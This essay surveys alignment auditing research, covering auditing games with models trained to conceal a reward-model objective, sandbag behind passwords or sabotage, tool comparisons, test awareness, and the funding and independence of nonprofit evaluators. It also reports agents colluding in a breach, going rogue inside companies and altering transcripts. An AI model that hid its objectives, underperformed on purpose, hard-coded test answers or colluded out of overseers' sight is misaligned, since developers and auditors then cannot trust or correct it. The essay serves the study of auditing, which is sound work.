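Goyal and colleagues trained their lie detectors on replies they had already labelled honest or dishonest. An auditor with a new model has no such labels, and may not know whether to look for lies, flattery, sabotage or something else. Researchers study this harder job with auditing games. They train a model to have a hidden trait, give it to auditors without telling them what the trait is, and see who finds it and with which tools.

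### Chocolate in every recipe

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the hidden objective of getting high scores from its reward model, a second model that rates answers during training.

They planted this objective in two stages. They first trained the model on text that included invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper, which supposedly listed 52 preferences that all reward models share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and others could hurt someone, such as a dislike of telling people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. The finished model puts chocolate in every recipe, asks for tips and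 breaks coding conventions. An auditor who notices these habits still has to work out that they have one cause.

Three of the four teams in the auditing game found the model's hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The result is often cited in favour of white-box access, but it doesn't show how much of the teams' success came from looking inside the model and how much came from reading its training data.

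Later work suggests that the training data mattered more. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) write in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that earlier successes at this game "crucially relied on training data access". They gave the same target to an AI agent. When the agent could search only the text from the first stage, it often searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. When it could also search the data from the second stage, it did worse because it spent most of its effort on that data.

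Sparse autoencoders contributed only a little to this success. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already replaced the human teams with AI agents to make the game repeatable. A single agent found the secret in 13% of runs under realistic conditions, and pooling the findings of many agents raised that to 42%. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same text as the target model, but they failed with one trained on text that left out the Oxford documents. The useful autoencoder may therefore have worked as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents, and an outsider would need the developer's training data to build one.

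Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder only on generic text. It didn't reliably help the agent, whether or not the agent could also search the training data. The autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but no clear feature for the idea of a biased reward model.

Some of the same clues can be found without reading activations. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores a model gives to possible next words before and after fine-tuning, to find the words that fine-tuning has made more likely. On a model with the same 52 planted beliefs, the method picked out "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language that features in one of the beliefs) and "AI", which points towards the common theme. But the method requires a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, which developers of closed models rarely offer.

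### Fifty-six models with something to hide

One game with one secret can't show which tools work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has 56 target models made from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model either on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a milder method and a stronger one that directly penalised confessions.

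The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and Sheshadri and colleagues gave it one extra tool at a time. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. They ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, only ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
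| Making the target write the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the target's reply for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools take the model out of its usual role, in which it may have learned to keep the secret. None of them reads activations. The helper model wrote a varied batch of prompts and ran them all, which the agent did badly on its own. When the agent had the text completion tool without the helper, it left the tool unused in two thirds of runs.

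Sheshadri and colleagues class these tools as black-box, but the tools go beyond what a person can do in a chat window. An outside auditor of a closed model would need the developer to let them bypass the chat format. That is a much smaller request than asking the developer to share activations, and on these results it would be the better one to make.

White-box tools helped with some kinds of model. On models trained on documents and only mildly trained to hide their faults, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with a white-box tool. On models trained on conversations with the same mild hiding, it stayed at about 34%. Against the stronger hiding method, white-box tools lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Poor clues can have this effect because they send an investigator after the wrong idea. The honesty tool, for example, often made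 target models produce confessions to faults they didn't have.

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, though they helped with individual behaviours. One target model was sceptical of AI regulation when a user brought up specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's active features included AI governance and criticism of government. With each of two black-box tools that used a helper model, the agent found the behaviour in 15 runs.

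At other times the autoencoder provided a good clue, but the agent didn't follow it up. One target model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returns the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent, or a person, might have used the clue. The low scores therefore reflect the limits of Haiku 4.5 as well as those of its tools, and auditors at the end of 2026 can use much stronger models.

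The results also depend heavily on how the researchers planted the secret. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% of runs against document-trained models with mild hiding, probably because it prompts them to reproduce the documents. On conversation-trained models with strong hiding, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which type a dangerous frontier model would resemble. Its misbehaviour could also be spread more widely through the model than a behaviour planted by brief fine-tuning, which would make it harder to find.

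### Guilty and innocent models

Every target model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so an agent isn't penalised for being too suspicious. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included models without the fault that the auditors were looking for. At the UK's AI Security Institute and two other organisations, one team prepared five models, and another had to work out which were deliberately underperforming on tests. Two of them did badly unless the prompt contained a secret password, and their better scores with the password proved that they had the ability. The other three had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives, that didn't affect their scores.

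The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes. They identified one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three benign ones. Getting one out of five right is worse than expected from random guessing. They had relied too much on transcripts, where the benign models' odd behaviour looked suspicious.

The probes were more useful than the transcripts, and correctly pointed to one sandbagging model on many tasks. But the double negatives also triggered them, and the auditors found the probes' scores hard to interpret or check. The auditors didn't use sparse autoencoders during the game. When Taylor and colleagues tried them afterwards, already knowing the answers, they saw some promise but no strong evidence that the autoencoders would have changed the result.

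The best method was fine-tuning each model on correct answers, which the auditors were allowed to do in another 80 person-hours of work. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored both sandbagging models' full performance. It also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, so the auditors' final score was still only two out of five. This may not matter for many audits. If the aim is to learn how dangerous a model could be, an auditor can briefly train every model and then measure it, without deciding which ones were sandbagging. This training may work less well on models that sandbag for their own reasons than on models with a password.

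Auditors have done better against models that weren't hiding anything. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's usual methods on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and accused neither of the others. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing, so any serious audit should do at least this well.

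### Translating activations into sentences

Newer white-box tools describe activations in ordinary language, so an auditor doesn't have to interpret thousands of numbered features. Anthropic's version, the natural language autoencoder, has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation, h, and writes a short explanation of it. The reconstructor receives only that explanation and tries to produce the original activation. Training makes the error as small as possible:

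L = average of ‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²

AV is the verbaliser and AR is the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report reconstruction quality as 1 − L/V, where L is the squared error of the reconstruction and V is the squared error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than that guess, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Their translators scored 0.6 to 0.8, so their squared error was 60–80% lower than that from guessing the average.

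This calculation doesn't reward an explanation for being true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. The researchers found little sign of one, since paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

False details are a bigger problem. One explanation referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. A user can catch that error by checking the transcript, but a false description of the model's reasoning is much harder to detect. Explanations were more reliable about general themes than about details, and claims that recurred at several points in a text were more likely to be true.

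In the game with the chocolate recipes, an AI auditor using this tool found the hidden objective in 12–15% of attempts without seeing the training data, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). With other tools, including sparse autoencoders, it succeeded in less than 3%. This is the best evidence so far that auditors can find a hidden motive by looking inside a model, although the auditor still failed in most attempts.

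Even this success rate may be higher than auditors could expect in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. The output of translators trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models. Auditors of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose, and might have to train several translators to find out.

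### Explaining behaviour that tests have already found

Anthropic has used the same tool in audits of real models before release, mostly to explain behaviour that other tests had found. Ordinary testing showed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. The tool's translations of the model's activations kept referring to that language well before the model used it, as if the user's native language were Russian. This helped explain the problem by leading the researchers to look for, and find, faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

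Another case could have looked like deception. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the right answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different number. The translations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. References to deception appeared only when it misreported the result, so the researchers think the model registered the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. An attribution graph supported one part of this account, that the model had already computed the answer.

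Looking inside a model may also show whether it recognises a test. Anthropic tested whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. It found signs of test awareness in 16% of transcripts, although Claude never wrote that it was being tested. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of coding problems, and below 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share.

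No one can check these figures against what the model really "believed", so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the figures changed as expected. The figures generally fell when the researchers made test questions more realistic, and rose when they altered activations to strengthen the model's representation of being tested. But on a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the tool found less awareness than the model had expressed in writing, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long reply. The percentages are useful for comparing tests, but 26% doesn't mean the model suspected a test exactly 26% of the time.

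Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test might give similar information. However, the model could answer dishonestly or notice clues only when asked. Looking inside the model for this information is probably a better use of an auditor's white-box access than searching for unknown secrets, because it helps the auditor decide how far to trust the behavioural tests that make up most of an audit.

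### Transluce's decoders and the problem of leading questions

Transluce has worked on the same idea with tools that answer questions about a model. Its Predictive Concept Decoders base their answers on a short list of concepts, which an auditor can check the answers against. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In August 2026, Transluce published work on scaling activation oracles to models with a trillion parameters, over ten times the size of the models in AuditBench.

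To train an oracle, researchers need activations for which they already know the right answer. For instance, they might give a model a hidden instruction to discuss quantum mechanics, record its activations and train the oracle to identify the topic. The oracle must then work on activations that no one can label, including any that reflect a real hidden motive.

A question can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles for Opus 4.6, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10% in either direction. When asked about a request concerning bypassing electronic locks, the oracle confidently replied with an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. Anthropic's translators make things up too, but they don't receive a question that could steer them. A translation that mentions Russian when nobody asked about languages is therefore better evidence than an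 oracle's yes to a question about Russian.

In AuditBench, activation oracles were among the two strongest white-box tools and beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The agents still did better overall with the best black-box tools.

### Two developers change direction

Researchers at Google DeepMind reported negative results for sparse autoencoders in 2025. Detectors built on sparse-autoencoder features were worse than ordinary linear probes at recognising unfamiliar kinds of harmful request. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that by December the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. They now choose practical safety problems and measure whether a method helps to solve them. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda described Anthropic's study of test awareness in Claude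 Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example of this approach.

Simple probes also have limits. Goyal and colleagues cite earlier research in which deception probes with white-box access only slightly outperformed black-box ones, and their own probes did badly on unfamiliar lies. Together with AuditBench, these results are fairly strong evidence against assuming that white-box access alone will make an audit much better. The evidence against sparse autoencoders is narrower. They have disappointed as detectors and as tools for AI auditors, but a person may still find them useful for getting ideas about what to test.

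Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had mainly tried to fully understand how models work, and now puts more weight on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Anthropic is starting to base production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

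That seems right, given the false details and the compute required. The translator generates hundreds of tokens about each activation. At 300 tokens each, covering every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating 3 million tokens, so a monitor has to read only a few activations or use a method that needs less compute.

One of Lindsey's reasons for the change is that black-box methods may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, auditors will learn less from what models write. White-box tools could then become more valuable without improving, and AuditBench's ranking, which is based on a much older model, might no longer hold.

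### What carries over from open models to closed ones

Open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at about 4.4 months in September, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. The true gap may be wider, because companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

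Research on auditing lags much further behind. AuditBench's main results and the sandbagging game both rely on Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024. The public copy of the chocolate-recipe model also relies on it, and anyone can download that copy's weights, training data and tools, according to *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*. A shared test model makes results easier to compare, but outsiders know far less about finding secrets in newly released models than in this two-year-old one.

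Open weights also don't usually come with the training data that was so useful in Anthropic's game. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. There are exceptions, such as a Swiss public consortium that released its national model's data along with the weights. For most open models, though, an auditor can examine every activation but can't search the training data for the document that caused a problem.

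Outsiders can't reproduce most of Anthropic's findings about Claude because the models are closed. They have no copy of Opus 4.6 from which to make a translator, and they can't examine the early version that answered in Russian or the faulty examples behind it. They also can't compare tests with private user conversations, which is how Anthropic showed that signs of test awareness were rare in normal use. They can only check the method, by training a translator for Llama or trying one on Neuronpedia.

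The methods themselves do seem to carry over from one model to another. Researchers had steered Llama 2 by adding the difference between its activations on two contrasting prompts. Anthropic used the same basic technique on Opus 4.6, subtracting a direction associated with being tested. Signs of test awareness then became less common, both in the translations and in what the model wrote.

A second example involves an exercise that researchers had previously used to train activation oracles and Transluce's decoders, in which a model learns to reproduce the text that led up to an activation. Anthropic tried it as preparation when training oracles for Opus 4.6. It often worked as well as Anthropic's own method and took less compute. But on one of the tests, some of the oracles with the most training ignored the question and tried to reproduce the text instead.

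In both cases the developer itself applied the method to its closed model. A nonprofit can therefore improve how a company examines its models even if the nonprofit cannot examine them.

Evaluators on a developer's premises may not get to look inside the model either. When METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, they relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched METR's 91-page report and found neither "activation" nor "interpretability" in it. The investigators couldn't even send questions to the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too.

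The agents had also slightly altered roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, so a record of their activations would have been a valuable second source. That record might not have been easy to use, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were large models that acted in complex environments and reasoned at length, and Google DeepMind's team wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with such models.

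## Whether nonprofits can afford the work and stay independent

Large agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face are expensive to study, and qualified specialists can earn far more at an AI company. The nonprofits rely mostly on donations, and some of their donors work for the companies under study. Money from those donors could help pay for this work but also make the evaluator less independent.

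### Budgets and staff

METR has the largest budget on record among these groups. Its 2024 US tax return, reproduced in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, lists revenue of $13.6 million, nearly all from donations, and spending of $8.2 million. Transluce's first return covers only the seven months from 29 May 2024. It lists revenue of $6.9 million and spending of $1.7 million, 28% of it on information technology, according to Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' filings. Around the start of 2026, Transluce set a target of raising $11 million that year. It planned to spend 60% of that on existing research, including a tenfold increase in its computing budget.

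Fortune reported that by January 2026 AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to fund 14 staff for two years. The full goal comes to about $464,000 per person per year, including whatever AVERI spends on computing and offices. The $7.5 million would have paid for the full team for about 14 months, or longer for the seven people Brundage listed at the launch. AVERI has probably raised more since.

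EleutherAI had an annual budget of under $3 million in February 2025, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). *Eleutherai Institute*, a profile by the bookkeeping company Holdings, lists revenue of $2.8 million for an unspecified year. EleutherAI has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators.

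NDIF's main funder announced a $9 million grant in 2024, but federal agencies usually commit such money in stages. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models* shows $6.2 million committed by August 2025 for work that runs until April 2028. NDIF lists a director, four co-investigators, three software engineers and an outreach manager.

| Organisation | Income | Spending | Staff | Main sources |
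|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $13.6 million, 2024 | $8.2 million, 2024 | About 35, 2026 | Foundations and individuals |
| Transluce | $6.9 million, June–December 2024 | $1.7 million, same period | 7, 2024 | Donations; some earned revenue |
| AVERI | $7.5 million raised by January 2026 | $13 million planned over two years | 7 at launch; 14 planned | Foundations, individuals, an insurance company |
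| EleutherAI | $2.8 million, year unstated | Under $3 million, early 2025 | 15, some part-time | Foundations and AI companies |
| Decode Research | — | — | — | Donations through its host; Anthropic among its funders |
| NDIF | $9 million grant over four years from 2024 | — | 9 named | US government |

Decode's entries are dashes because a hosted project's money normally appears in its host's accounts, so Decode has no separate tax return showing its budget.

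METR's 2024 spending, Transluce's target, half of AVERI's two-year goal, EleutherAI's budget and a quarter of NDIF's grant add up to roughly $31 million a year, though the figures come from different years. AVERI estimates that an audit at the lowest assurance level costs $300,000–600,000, so METR's 2024 budget would have paid for between 14 and 27 audits. If the third assurance level cost $4 million a year per company, auditing five developers would cost $20 million a year, well above METR's 2024 revenue. The nonprofits can therefore pay for occasional audits, but not for continuous ones at every frontier company.

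### How large a model fits on a public machine

The computing limit is easiest to see at NDIF. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, its service runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, using nodes (single servers) with H200 and A40 chips. *The Fabric* doesn't give the number of nodes NDIF uses. *Delta Hardware and Network*, from NCSA, which runs Delta, lists eight H200 nodes in total, with eight chips each. ACCESS's guide for researchers, *Delta GPU*, gives the memory of each H200 as 141 GB, so one node has 8 × 141 = 1,128 GB.

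The size of a model's weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one, which is two at the usual 16-bit precision.

| Model size | Weights at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion parameters | 810 GB | 405 GB | About 203 GB |
| 1 trillion parameters | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

Llama 3.1 405B is the largest model featured in NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. At 16 bits, it fits on one H200 node, with 318 GB left for activations and users' experiments. A trillion-parameter model needs at least two nodes at the same precision. ACCESS limits ordinary users to one H200 node per job, so they couldn't run a model that large at 16 bits, although NDIF may have its own arrangement with NCSA.

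At 8 bits per parameter, the trillion-parameter model would fit on one node with 128 GB to spare. Some developers already release weights in a compact format. Otherwise, an auditor would have to compress the weights, which changes the model slightly, and then check that the behaviour in question was still there.

Training needs much more memory. Fully fine-tuning a model with a common method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer also has to store a proposed change to each weight and running averages of earlier changes. Llama 405B would need 6,480 GB, or six of Delta's eight H200 nodes. Auditors can use less memory by training only a small add-on, but the memory requirement still matters because brief fine-tuning was the best technique in the sandbagging game.

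Delta's 64 H200s also serve researchers in other fields. Jobs waited an average of 4.8 hours for an H200 node over a recent 30-day period, and the longest wait was 74 hours. NCSA's *DeltaAI Hardware and Network* lists 608 H100 chips on a sister machine, but each has less memory than an H200. NDIF offers its publicly funded computing to researchers with a US affiliation or collaborator, so a nonprofit based elsewhere would need an American partner.

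AI companies have far larger budgets. The Chronicle of Philanthropy cites costs of more than $100 million to train what was then OpenAI's latest model and $191 million for Google's Gemini. The Gemini figure is 21 times NDIF's four-year grant. It is also an old estimate for one model and excludes the many experiments that developers run before and during a large training run, so it greatly understates what they now spend on research computing.

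An auditor doesn't have to match that spending. Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection study used very little computing power. Evaluators inside a company can also use its machines, as Transluce will at OpenAI. A shortage of computing power is most limiting when outsiders want to build tools for the largest open models, or repeat a company's experiment without asking the company for computing power.

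### Cash, credits and shares

Most of these groups accept some help from AI companies, but they set different limits on what they accept. The table also includes Apollo Research, now a for-profit company, for contrast. A dash means the rule is unconfirmed.

| | Transluce | METR | AVERI | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from developers | Allowed if disclosed; none in 2025 | Refused | Refused from frontier developers | Fees at market rates; no separate grants or investment from companies it evaluates |
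| Gifts from developers' staff | Allowed; yearly share disclosed | Refused from frontier companies' staff | Accepted from non-executives | — |
| Computing credits | Allowed; disclosed in the research that uses them | Accepted | Accepted | — |
| Equity in developers | The organisation holds none | — | — | — |
| Recusal | Anyone who works for the developer or has a significant financial interest in it | — | — | Anyone with a financial interest |

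METR used to accept gifts from AI companies' employees. METR's founder, Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it was open to them as long as they made up less than half its funding and didn't come from senior decision-makers. METR now refuses any donation made by frontier companies' employees or at their direction. Refusing donations made at their direction matters because wealthy donors often give through a fund that holds the money and follows their recommendations.

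METR still uses free tokens from the companies it evaluates, which Barnes listed among its conflicting incentives. Several companies gave METR free access for general research as well as for particular evaluations. Free access for evaluations is fairly harmless, because an evaluator has to use a model to test it, but free access for other work is closer to a gift, since METR would otherwise have to pay for it.

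AVERI has a similar rule and takes credits but no cash from frontier developers, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). By its launch, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab had offered it credits. Having several suppliers makes AVERI less dependent on any one of them, though not on the industry as a whole.

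Transluce's policy doesn't define "significant", so it is unclear whether an evaluator who owns $20,000 of a developer's shares would have to step aside. The policy does count interests held through a spouse or dependent. EleutherAI and Decode have taken money directly from AI companies. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists Hugging Face and Stability AI among EleutherAI's funders, and Anthropic has helped fund Decode's Neuronpedia. Such funding is less worrying for a group that builds public tools than for one that publishes evaluations of its funder's models.

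### Donations from employees after Anthropic's listing

Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted gifts from their personal holdings. It received nothing from AI developers as organisations, so Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have both used its transcript software, Docent, apparently didn't pay for it that year.

Anthropic's shares began trading publicly in November 2026, which will probably make such gifts larger. Employees of a private company can usually sell shares only when the company arranges it. After a listing and any lock-up period, they can sell to anyone or give shares to a charity. Lock-ups often last about six months, so the effect is more likely to appear in accounts for 2027 than for 2026.

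If Anthropic employees' gifts to Transluce tripled and its other income stayed the same, their gifts would rise from 32% to 59% of its income. Transluce's published policy sets no upper limit, and it counts donors as developers' employees only if they work for a developer when they give. An engineer who left Anthropic with $5 million in shares and donated some of it a month later would not count. If the listing encourages rich employees to leave, the reported percentage could fall while Transluce came to depend more on Anthropic wealth. Counting former employees who still own shares would fix this.

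The number of donors matters too. If one person gives 32% of Transluce's revenue, that person could force layoffs by stopping their gifts, but no single donor could do so if the money came from forty people. *Our Funding*, from the AI trends nonprofit Epoch AI, is more informative because it lists donations of $70,000 or more by donor, date and amount.

A donor who keeps shares in Anthropic also has a financial reason to dislike bad news about it. If a critical report lowered the share price by 5%, a donor with $10 million in shares would lose $500,000. Evaluators who work inside the company may learn facts that could move the share price, and trading on them would be illegal. Anthropic may therefore want more control over when evaluators publish.

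The listing could help evaluators, because investors have their own reason to want audits and could press the company to pay for them. Fortune noted before the listing that shareholders might sue if a listed AI company hadn't employed auditors and something went wrong.

### The reply to the charge of capture

Critics worry about friendships between evaluators and developers as well as about money. The best reply to the worry about money is that an Anthropic employee's gift gives Anthropic no power over the recipient. The employee can't withdraw Transluce's access to a model, and Transluce refuses any funding that would give a donor editorial control or put a subject off limits. No donor provides a majority of AVERI's funding. Some employees may donate because they think their employer needs closer scrutiny. Brundage told Fortune that AVERI's donors from AI companies "know where the bodies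 are buried" and want more accountability.

Transluce's work on OpenAI supports this reply. Transluce published a series of embarrassing findings about the company after a year in which OpenAI employees had provided 6% of Transluce's revenue. But Anthropic employees gave over five times as much, and Transluce's best-known investigations in 2026 were mostly about OpenAI's agents. Transluce was following the evidence, so this focus isn't a sign of bias, but it leaves readers knowing less about how Transluce would handle an equally damaging discovery about Anthropic.

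Savings probably protect an evaluator's independence better than a promise of editorial freedom does, because a nonprofit with little money in reserve can't easily risk upsetting its largest donor. At the end of 2024, Transluce had $5.2 million in net assets, enough for about 22 months at that year's rate of spending, though the organization has grown since. METR had $5.4 million, enough for about eight months. EleutherAI's assets of $845,000 equaled less than four months of its revenue.

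Refusing employees' donations doesn't remove every link to Anthropic either. Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in the company, supports AVERI. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it also backed EleutherAI. It gave about $1.1 million for David Bau's research at Northeastern, according to Longterm Wiki's *Northeastern University — Large Language Model Interpretability Research*. In October 2026 it gave Epoch AI $22.7 million, more than METR's revenue in 2024. The Omidyar Network, which also funds EleutherAI, decided in 2024 to take a stake in Anthropic. A funder with many grantees and an indirect interest in one developer is less of a problem than a developer paying its own evaluator, but several of these groups would be in financial trouble at once if Coefficient Giving changed its priorities.

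### Competing for staff

EleutherAI employees have tripled or quadrupled their pay by moving to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The best-paid employee listed in METR's 2024 tax return received about $274,000, including pay from related organisations. METR spent $4.1 million on salaries that year. Tripling them would have raised its total spending to about $16.4 million, nearly $3 million more than it took in. Barnes said METR's central constraint was hiring excellent researchers and engineers, and that fundraising limited recruitment because AI companies' pay was rising so fast.

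People accept less money for work they believe in. When OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015, it offered ten leading researchers a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted. But OpenAI later turned to investors because donations couldn't pay for the computing it wanted. Foundations now ask Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, how they can be sure EleutherAI won't do the same. She had already turned down a venture capitalist's promise to raise $100 million if EleutherAI gave up its nonprofit status.

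Goodfire can raise much more because it is a business. Its $50 million funding round in 2025 was about six times what METR spent the previous year, and it can also offer employees shares. But its investors, including Anthropic, expect a profit, and AI developers are some of its most obvious customers. This seems a good way to fund interpretability research, but it gives the public less reason to rely on Goodfire's assessment of a customer.

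Transluce is trying to combine donations with earned revenue. In its fundraising appeal, it said earned revenue made up about 20% of its funding and proposed to build this into a sustainable business, with donations paying for public work that customers wouldn't buy. Users of its tool Docent include the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, and such customers would let Transluce earn money without charging the companies it investigates.

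Brundage thinks auditors can partly overcome the shortage by forming teams that combine cybersecurity testers with people from accounting firms, safety nonprofits and universities. An accountant can check whether a company followed its release procedure without being an expert in reinforcement learning. The team would still need people who can judge whether a sabotage test is any good, and they are the people AI companies most want to hire.

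### Public money and a levy on developers

Governments already pay for some of this work. The UK's AI Security Institute has funded METR, and both METR and Transluce have contracts with the European Union's AI Office. Public money makes evaluators less dependent on AI wealth but more dependent on politics. When NSF announced NDIF's grant, its programme director said the project fitted the goals of a White House executive order on safe AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. NDIF kept its grant but will need new funding after April 2028.

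A compulsory levy would provide steadier funding. Brundage's proposed auditor of auditors would offer salaries above government levels and could impose fines. It is modelled on an accounting board that listed companies and brokers fund through a compulsory fee, so they can't withdraw funding if they dislike its conclusions. A levy on AI developers could also pay for the audits themselves. If five developers had combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.02% would raise the $20 million needed to audit all of them at the third assurance level.

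The developers should have no say in which auditor gets the money, or they could reward lenient ones, as they can now. A public body, such as the clearinghouse proposed by the Federation of American Scientists, could choose instead. It would also need to fund work that no company has requested, because a levy spent only on scheduled audits wouldn't have paid anyone to search an old German wiki for stray agents.

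Computing credits could work the same way. Developers could pay part of the levy in credits, and the public body could distribute them, so that METR would no longer have to rely on Anthropic to donate the tokens it uses to test Claude. The EU's Code of Practice already calls for developers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators free access, Fortune reported, which makes that access less dependent on developers' goodwill.

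## What invited evaluators have been able to find and publish

Free access benefits the public only if evaluators use it to reach conclusions the developer wouldn't have published and readers can check the reasoning. There is little evidence to judge by so far. METR took part in all four of the best-documented cases from 2026, once with a researcher from Redwood Research, so they may reflect METR's work more than that of invited evaluators in general. A dash means unconfirmed.

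| Subject | Access | Time | Main finding | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue agents at four companies | Best internal models with raw chain of thought; facts about use and monitoring | 16 February–16 March | Small rogue deployments were plausible, very robust ones weren't | Companies chose which non-public facts to release and could leave silently |
| GPT-5.6 Sol at OpenAI | The model, its chain of thought and a questionnaire | — | No reliable capability figure | Non-disclosure agreement; OpenAI approved the text |
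| Research speed at Anthropic | Internal data, a private risk report and about 15 interviews | 12 August–29 October | Progress about twice as fast on well-specified tasks | Anthropic could redact anything non-public |
| Breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | About 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages and files | Six days on site | About 1,200 agents colluded and 700 joined the attack | Seven agreed questions; OpenAI could redact anything non-public |

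### One report on four companies

The first case is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, which examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and told it how staff used and monitored AI. METR first wrote a private report for each company. After each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could release, METR wrote the public report.

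METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. It expected agents to become more capable of this within months.

None of the companies had the right to approve the public report, which METR considers a real improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could have withdrawn before approving the release of its information, and METR would not have disclosed the withdrawal. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left, readers would have seen a report on four companies, with no mention of the other two. Nothing suggests that this happened, but readers cannot rule it out.

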